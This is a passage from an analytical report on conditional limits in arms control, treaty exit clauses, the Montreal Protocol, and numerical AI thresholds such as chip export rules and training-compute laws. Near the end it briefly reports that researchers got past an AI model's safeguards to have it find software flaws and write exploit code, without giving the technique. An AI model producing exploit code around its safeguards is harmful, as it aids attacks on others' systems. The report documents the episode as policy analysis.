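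Opponents replied that the Pentagon had had more than nine years to prepare. The United States had also fought since its 2003 invasion of Iraq with only one known use of cluster munitions, a 2009 strike in Yemen. This is limited evidence that the military could do without them, because an army fighting insurgents has few massed targets. The opponents' stronger objection was that Shanahan had set no deadline for replacing the old shells. If the shortage of better shells was temporary, he could have postponed the date by a few years or limited the exception to Korea. He did neither, so the armed forces could delay the replacement indefinitely.

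The standard still had some force outside the Pentagon. Since late 2007, Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. When President Biden decided in July 2023 to send old artillery shells to Ukraine, he had to use a legal power to bypass that rule, and the Pentagon had to publicly defend the shells' failure rate, which it put at no more than 2.35 percent. At that rate, a thousand shells with 72 submunitions each would leave about 1,700 submunitions unexploded. Critics pointed to much higher rates in earlier Pentagon statements, and officials did not publish the test data that might have settled the dispute.

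Biden left the 2017 policy in place. In September 2025 the Army reportedly ordered a new artillery shell, the XM1208, with nine submunitions designed to meet the 1 percent standard. This was the replacement the 2008 promise had called for, ordered nearly seven years after the deadline.

### A standard fixed by treaty

The governments that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions considered a permitted failure rate but rejected it, because Israel's use of the M85 submunition in Lebanon in 2006 had shown that submunitions could fail far more often in combat than their makers claimed. The M85's makers said that a self-destruct device kept failures to about 1 percent or less. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, examined strike sites and found a failure rate of about 10 percent.

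The Convention exempts a weapon from its ban only if it meets all of five design requirements. The weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and attack a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. Anyone with the weapon's specifications can check most of these requirements by counting and weighing.

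The two standards give different results. The Convention does not ban the German SMArt 155 shell, which has two heavy submunitions that search for vehicles. It does ban the American CBU-105, which met the Pentagon's standard according to its maker, because it has too many submunitions and each is too light. The new XM1208 has few enough submunitions, but they are meant to cover an area rather than seek single targets.

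Design requirements would ban a small submunition that worked 99.9 percent of the time and allow an unreliable one that had the right features. But a government cannot make a weapon pass by choosing easier test conditions. Parties must also report each year on their stocks, and can ask one another to explain doubtful conduct. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

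The wording does not account for all of this. The United States, Russia and China, which had some of the strongest reasons to keep the weapons, never joined. The countries that joined had already decided they could manage without most cluster munitions.

Some states have since withdrawn. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which belongs to neither treaty. None claimed that mines had become safer or that the treaty could be read differently.

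Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Under the treaty, a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine could not leave immediately. Several other parties objected, but they had no practical way to make Ukraine comply while it was under invasion.

A standard fixed by treaty therefore did not stop governments from leaving when they felt sufficiently threatened, but it made leaving slower and more public. The five governments that left the landmine treaty had to explain their reasons to every other party and wait six months, and the ban still applied to everyone who stayed. The Pentagon, by contrast, cancelled its cluster munition standard with a memorandum.

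### What the dropped promises achieved

The 2008 promise most clearly affected purchasing. It gave the Army a reason to pay for a rocket warhead without submunitions, and American forces kept that warhead after the promise ended. The landmine promise helped Spider get funding, and the 2004 policy that replaced it still ended American use of persistent mines. Purchasing changes take longer to reverse than policies because it takes years to restart production of a weapon the government has stopped buying.

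The promises probably had less effect on how the United States fought. Its forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991 or cluster munitions since 2003, but there were other reasons for this. The treaties had made these weapons embarrassing to use, many allies had banned them, and the wars in those years offered few suitable targets. Nobody can confidently separate these influences from the effect of the promises.

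A clear number was more useful than a vague condition, even though the Pentagon judged both. No one could prove that it had wrongly rejected an alternative to landmines, because it had never said what a suitable alternative would do. The old cluster shells clearly failed their numerical standard, so the Pentagon had to abandon the rule openly, and Congress could keep the same number in its export law.

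| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| States review the legality of each new weapon under Article 36 | Continuously since 1978 | Carried out by the 15 to 20 parties known to run reviews; unclear for most others |
| Senior American officials approve autonomous weapons before development and fielding | No publicly known case | Untested, as far as the public record shows |
| The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons expires after ten years | November 2022 | Rewritten; the new version came two months later |
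| The United States joins the landmine ban if it fields suitable alternatives | 2006 | Rewritten in 2004 |
| The United States gives up persistent mines after 2010 | End of 2010 | Carried out |
| The United States uses only cluster munitions that leave at most 1 percent unexploded | End of 2018 | Rewritten in 2017 |
| A party may leave the cluster munitions treaty after six months' notice | March 2025 | Carried out by Lithuania |
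| A party at peace may leave the landmine treaty after six months' notice | December 2025 to February 2026 | Carried out by five countries |

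## What do comparisons across many agreements show?

Studies of many agreements explain fairly well why governments include end dates and exit clauses, but offer much less evidence on whether such clauses make governments keep to a limit. The best evidence that a limit can tighten as planned comes from a single environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which had advantages that arms control usually lacks.

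### How common are end dates and exits?

The cases in the earlier sections are mostly famous, so they may not be typical. To study ordinary agreements, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their agreements. The sample, described in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019), covers agreements from 1925 to 2004 on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

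According to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009), trained coders answered more than 500 questions about the text of each agreement. Other people judged what problem the governments had been trying to solve, such as a temptation to cheat. This separation matters because a coder who had just read an end date might infer from it that the governments were uncertain about the future. At least two coders read each text independently, and on average they disagreed on about 4 percent of the quantitative questions.

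Most of the agreements have an end date, including more than 80 percent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 percent let a party withdraw and 19 percent have an escape clause, which resembles the release clauses in the naval treaties. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have none of these provisions. Arms treaties are therefore not unusual in allowing exits.

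*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) reports that governments choose end dates for agreements more often when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less often when a limited term has large drawbacks. In the case of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept quotas that lasted a few years. Cooperation continued for decades through a series of temporary agreements, and by 1983 three renegotiations had cut Brazil's share from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

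End dates also seem to speed up bargaining. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. That fits the SALT II protocol on cruise missiles, which both sides could accept because its term was short. But governments may also bargain longer over permanent agreements because those cover more important subjects.

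Koremenos goes further and argues that limited duration often prevents agreements from failing. The coffee case supports this, but the statistical tests only show when governments choose end dates. They don't show whether agreements with end dates last longer or get better compliance.

### How different are security agreements?

An earlier version of the sample, with 145 agreements, breaks down the problems by subject.

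| Problem the governments faced | Economics (71) | Environment (25) | Human rights (24) | Security (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about future conditions | 80% | 48% | 43% | 68% |
| Uncertainty about what other parties are doing | 1% | 28% | 52% | 8% |
| Temptation to cheat | 29% | 20% | 30% | 24% |

Security agreements look fairly ordinary on these figures, but there are only 25 of them, so each counts for four percentage points. The 8 percent in which the parties worried about what the other side was doing are two agreements. That worry dominated the talks on test bans and missiles, so the security category is evidently a poor guide to arms control. Koremenos notes that many of the agreements in it implement a 1951 American military aid law.

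The difference is clearer in monitoring. In Koremenos's chapter *(Re)discovering the continent*, 63 percent of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

Arms control may also be unusual in its notice periods for withdrawal. A long notice period gives the remaining parties time to react, so a country gains less by leaving suddenly. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) credits this argument to Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) adds that Koremenos found longer notice periods in agreements where parties are tempted to cheat.

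Several arms treaties have short notice periods, although this reasoning suggests they should have long ones. According to Finke, a four-month notice period is only at the 28th percentile among the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months, and the ABM Treaty six. This is probably because a government that fears for its survival wants to be able to leave quickly, and accepts that its rivals can do the same.

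### Why is arms control rare?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why governments so often sign nothing, which a sample of signed agreements can't explain. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less, so it is puzzling that they seldom do.

The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons, for example, learns how to attack the base.

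In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other would respond with war or an arms race. A deal can work without inspectors if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the value of cheating, where λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is what the cheater risks. *S* is the value a deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and the other state can offer this value as a reward for compliance. The bracket is the chance of exposure, either because the weapon appears or because monitors detect unfinished work, which they do with probability τ. δ is slightly below 1 because future gains count for less.

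Suppose, in arbitrary units, that δ is 0.95, *S* is 3, *G* is 12 and *k* is 0.2. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors must detect unfinished work at least 26 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 percent, that rises to at least 66 percent. Monitoring must therefore be much better for weapons that a country can build quickly.

When satellites and spies can't provide enough information to catch cheating, inspections might. But what inspectors learn also improves their state's prospects in a war, and past some point that state would rather use the information than keep the deal. No deal is possible if catching cheating requires inspections beyond that point. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however tempting it was to cheat.

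Coe and Vaynman test this on three cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements covered arms that each side could monitor from outside. The two governments accepted inspectors only when they thought the risk to their secrets was fairly small, as in the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

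The 1963 test ban, which needed no inspectors after Khrushchev rejected them as spies, fits the theory well.

The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on nuclear tests fits Coe and Vaynman's account less well. They argue that domestic opposition matters mainly because the monitoring that would satisfy sceptics reveals too much. But distant seismic stations could have monitored a lower limit without revealing anything new, and American officials still refused to accept a lower limit.

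Their evidence has other limits. They chose the three periods for variety, not at random. The arms races in those periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending was caused by fear of inspectors. They also say spies could reliably verify the interwar limits on battleships. Spies could count ships, but Germany still understated the size of *Bismarck*.

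According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) adds a political explanation, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Which weapons have states given up?

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth surveyed attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. In the version published by CNAS, they count an attempt as successful only if it changed what states developed, built, deployed or used, so a treaty that everyone signed but ignored counts as a failure.

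They explain success by how much states want a limit and how easily they can keep it. States want a limit more when the weapon seems horrible or destabilising, and less when it is militarily valuable. Military value matters most, which is why states have mostly given up chemical weapons in war but kept nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. A limit is easier to keep when the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice, others can check that they do, and only a few countries need to agree.

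Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon ended.

This result is discouraging for capability-triggered commitments, which are conditional almost by definition. But the American–Soviet missile treaties often worked despite very complicated rules. They bound only two countries and limited what each built in peacetime, so nobody had to apply the rules during a battle.

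Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little, while fear of retaliation matters a great deal. James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, cited by Lamberth and Scharre, found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on gas warfare on condition that it would stop binding them if another country broke it.

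The survey is useful for spotting patterns, but its categories depend heavily on judgment. "Horribleness" is hard to measure, and by the survey's own account it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. It is also easy to decide that a weapon had little military value once armies have given it up.

### The selection problem

In all these comparisons, a clause may appear alongside success without having caused it, because governments choose which agreements to sign and set the terms to suit the situation.

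Suppose there are 100 agreements on easy subjects, of which 90 percent hold, and 100 on hard subjects, of which 30 percent hold. Governments put strict inspections in 80 of the easy agreements and 20 of the hard ones, and the inspections have no effect. Of the 100 agreements with inspections, 78 hold (72 easy and 6 hard). Of the 100 without, 42 hold (18 easy and 24 hard). A researcher who ignored how hard the subjects were would conclude that inspections nearly double the success rate.

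The bias can also run the other way. If governments demand inspections mainly from rivals they distrust, agreements with inspections will fail more often even if the inspections help.

Koremenos deals with part of this by coding the underlying problem separately from the text. But a researcher also needs cases in which similar governments facing the same problem chose different clauses, and there will be few of these if governments fit clauses to problems as skilfully as Koremenos argues. Coe and Vaynman include negotiations that failed, which helps explain why agreements are rare, but they can't study deals that nobody thought worth proposing. Complete bans may hold better partly because governments agree to them only for weapons they can do without, such as blinding lasers.

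### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

Studying the Montreal Protocol partly avoids the problem, because the same countries used two procedures side by side. The protocol is an environmental treaty, and no government's security depended on the chemicals it restricted. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

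Governments began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed them to research, as Finke notes, but set no binding limits. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and required cuts of 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years to comply.

The drafters expected to learn more, so Article 6 required the parties to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Before each review, expert panels had to report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

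After a review, the parties could "adjust" the limits on any chemical already listed. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' total consumption could decide. A later amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, without new ratification, and a country that objects can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

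In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the date for developed countries to the start of 1996.

The review was automatic, but the parties still had to decide whether to tighten the limit, even if scientists reported a larger hole in the ozone layer. The American test ban proposal of 1960, which never took effect, had a similar structure.

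### Procedure or substitutes?

The London meeting gives the clearest evidence that the adjustment procedure mattered. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At the London meeting, the parties both adjusted the CFC limits and added other chemicals, including the solvent methyl chloroform. The adjustments took effect for every party in March 1991. The amendment took effect 17 months later, in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it.

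The procedure probably did not cause the phase-out, though, because the biggest producers had settled on that direction before anyone used it. In March 1988, before the Protocol was in force, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere. Days later DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, announced that it would stop making CFCs. A year later, the European Community and President George H. W. Bush both called for a phase-out by 2000, Bush on the condition that safe substitutes were available.

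A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. Once their own governments were set to restrict CFCs, the companies had good reason to want the same rules for their competitors. Arms control rarely has an equivalent, because a better weapon for one country leaves its rival worse off.

Trade rules and money brought other countries into the Montreal Protocol. Parties had to ban CFC imports from countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to help developing countries switch away from CFCs, and China and India joined the treaty within two years.

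Monitoring was also easier than in arms control. Companies and governments could report CFC production without revealing military secrets, and scientists could check the total by sampling the air, which did not require access to military bases. Cheating still continued for years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

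The selection problem remains. Governments may already have expected substitutes to appear, and accepted adjustments they could not veto for that reason. Still, the procedure made a decision by the main producers binding on every party, and regular reviews let governments act on new evidence without negotiating a new treaty each time.

| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The parties review the limits at least every four years | From 1990 | Carried out |
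| The parties may tighten limits on listed chemicals after a review | 1990 and 1992 | Carried out |
| Developed countries cut CFC consumption by 50 percent | Mid-1998 | Rewritten in 1990 and 1992 as a phase-out, due by 1996 |
| A two-thirds majority may impose an adjustment if consensus fails | Not needed for the CFC phase-out | Untested |

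## How have numerical thresholds for AI fared?

Governments that have set numerical limits for AI since 2022 mostly change them when they choose, whereas the Montreal Protocol required its parties to review their limits on a schedule. The United States has repeatedly rewritten its limits on AI chips, first because chip makers designed products to fit them and later because a president wanted to increase sales. The legal limits on training compute have not changed, although developers now need much less computing power to reach a given level of ability. In 2026 the US government adopted a threshold based on what models can do, but kept it secret.

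### Chips built to the limit

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it would normally refuse one. The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, found by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The second was 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave chips waiting for data.

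Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was then selling the A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its bandwidth was exactly 600. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its bandwidth cut to 400. In 2023 it modified the much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The rule covered neither new chip because each reached only one of its two limits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

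The computer export limits of the 1990s rose as ordinary machines improved, but officials meant the limit on chips to stay fixed. National security adviser Jake Sullivan had said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit holds the target country back more each year as chips improve, but it also gives chip designers a constant number to design around.

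In October 2023 the department dropped the bandwidth test. It kept the old score under the name total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density was meant to stop sellers from dividing a powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

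- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the second condition's threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368/814 = 2.9, below the third condition's density threshold.

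| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The A800 and H800 were clear evasions, since customers could still train advanced models on them. The H20 is a harder case. It was less than a sixth as fast as an H100 for training, as the drafters wanted. But a model generating text has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and the 2023 rule did not measure memory speed. This omission became more important from late 2024, when developers began getting better answers by letting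 models compute for longer.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. The government imposed it by letter, without publishing a new threshold. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

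In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. The H200 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit. A January 2026 rule implemented the decision. It kept the 2023 licence requirements, but the department would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers also had to show that American buyers had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and limit shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 with a TPP of about 36,000, remained above the new ceiling.

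The January rule partly restored the approach Sullivan had rejected, which let China buy chips a generation behind the best. There was a reasonable argument for it, since China could already make a chip, Huawei's 910C, that scores about 12,500 by the same formula. The new memory limit also fixed a fault in the 2023 rule. But Huawei could make far fewer chips than Nvidia, so quantity mattered as much as the speed of each chip. The sequence of events also suggests that officials chose the numbers to fit a sale the president had already approved. In late February 2026, Nvidia said it had licences for small amounts and had not yet earned any revenue from them.

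### Training compute in law

Chip limits restrict what a buyer can get. Training compute thresholds apply to developers, and crossing one usually means extra testing or paperwork. A developer can estimate its position with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is there because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error.

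Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it requires | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | The commerce secretary |
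| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member states object |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |
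| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |

No government appears to have changed any of these numbers. The US threshold ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump rescinded the order that contained it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). No publicly known model had crossed it by then. New York renegotiated much of its law after the legislature passed it in June 2025, but kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

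Congress may remove the state thresholds before anyone updates them. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that federal law absorb the state rules and then override them. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this could leave a gap, because the state laws already work while the federal tests meant to replace them do not exist yet. Under OpenAI's plan, federal evaluators would have to examine a model before release, but they could not block it, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline.

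By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. Only a few were above 10²⁶. The first was probably xAI's Grok 3, released a month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch projected that about ten models would pass 10²⁶ by 2026. Later totals are partly guesswork because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

### Is compute still a useful proxy?

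The main objection to compute thresholds is that better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace continued, performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, after 4.5 halvings, which is a reduction of about 23-fold. Across the plausible range, the reduction would be between about 6-fold and 150-fold.

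DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched or beat Llama 3.1, which was released only five months earlier and used more than eleven times as much compute.

A second problem is that the thresholds count the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74 percent of the problems on a hard mathematics exam with one attempt each. With no additional training, it solved 83 percent when it made 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's legislature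 anticipated this, and its June 2025 bill covered some distilled models regardless of their own training compute.

The thresholds also cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Raising the thresholds would reduce the number of models covered but exempt more capable ones. Computer export controls faced the same trade-off in the 1990s.

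An indexed threshold would at least keep the list of covered models short. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. The Biden administration came close to indexing in January 2025. It proposed to control exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted any model weaker than the best one already free to download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

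Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler in a 2024 paper, accept most of these criticisms. They argue that compute should be only a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute is also cheap to measure, and outsiders can partly check it from chip purchases and electricity use.

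This defence works when crossing the threshold brings only light obligations. If a harmless model crosses 10²⁶ FLOP in California, its developer has to publish some documents, which is a tolerable burden for a false alarm. The defence works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter misses. The EU can designate such a model anyway, on grounds that include its test results and number of users. California has no similar power, so its law would not cover a new developer that reached a dangerous ability with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

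### A classified test

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dropped compute altogether. It told officials to build a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order made all of this voluntary and ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement.

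Measuring ability directly avoids the problems with compute thresholds but is harder to do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a benchmark a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. Nguyen, in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here*, points out that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone and become a potent cyber tool once connected to other software. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it.

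There is a good argument for keeping such a test secret. Nvidia could build the H20 because it knew the limit was 2,400, and a published cyber benchmark might give attackers ideas. However, the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, so the companies best placed to design around the threshold may learn where it is, while customers, researchers and most of Congress do not. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but using a public compute or capability screen to tell developers whether the government will review their model.

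### Eighteen days in June

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

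The government did not publish its reasons, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code.

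Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look minor, but it named the models it had tested, including some from other companies, so others could check the claim. If the claim is right, a failure of safeguards that gave users nothing new set off the restriction, rather than a model reaching a dangerous level of ability.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts 18 days of worldwide shutdown and argues that the government needs intermediate options.

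This was the most forceful action the US government had taken against an AI model, and it involved no known threshold. The classified test was not due until August, so the department used existing export control powers. Anthropic supported giving the government a power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear procedures. It noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a weakness in a model's safeguards, and proposed scoring such weaknesses on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. That is unsurprising, since Anthropic drafted the scale afterwards, but with a published scale both sides would still have had to argue about the same facts.

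### The unpublished framework

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. The wider release followed on 9 July, after officials approved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the restriction on Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The two think tanks usually disagree about regulation, which makes their agreement here more convincing. OpenAI had already been working with the government, so its compliance doesn't prove that it felt threatened, but its chief executive publicly called the delay bad news.

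On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies the voluntary framework, which it said it would not publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that a covered model must be closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said the last two terms were not clearly defined. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have reached those anyway. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,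 reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

When a threshold is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials followed it. If the government reviews one company's model but not a rival's, for example, outsiders cannot tell whether the models scored differently or officials favored one company.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short accord. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

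1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

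The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no legal duties.

The accord contains no capability trigger. It calls for the same controls whatever a model can do, and it sets no level at which a company must add safeguards, delay a release or tell the government. The closest it comes to a condition is a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, with no criteria for deciding when. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An outside auditor could still be useful, because most of the thresholds that companies have set for themselves depend on their own measurements.

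The labels fit the published thresholds better than the secret ones. The June restriction has no label because the government never stated a condition for it.

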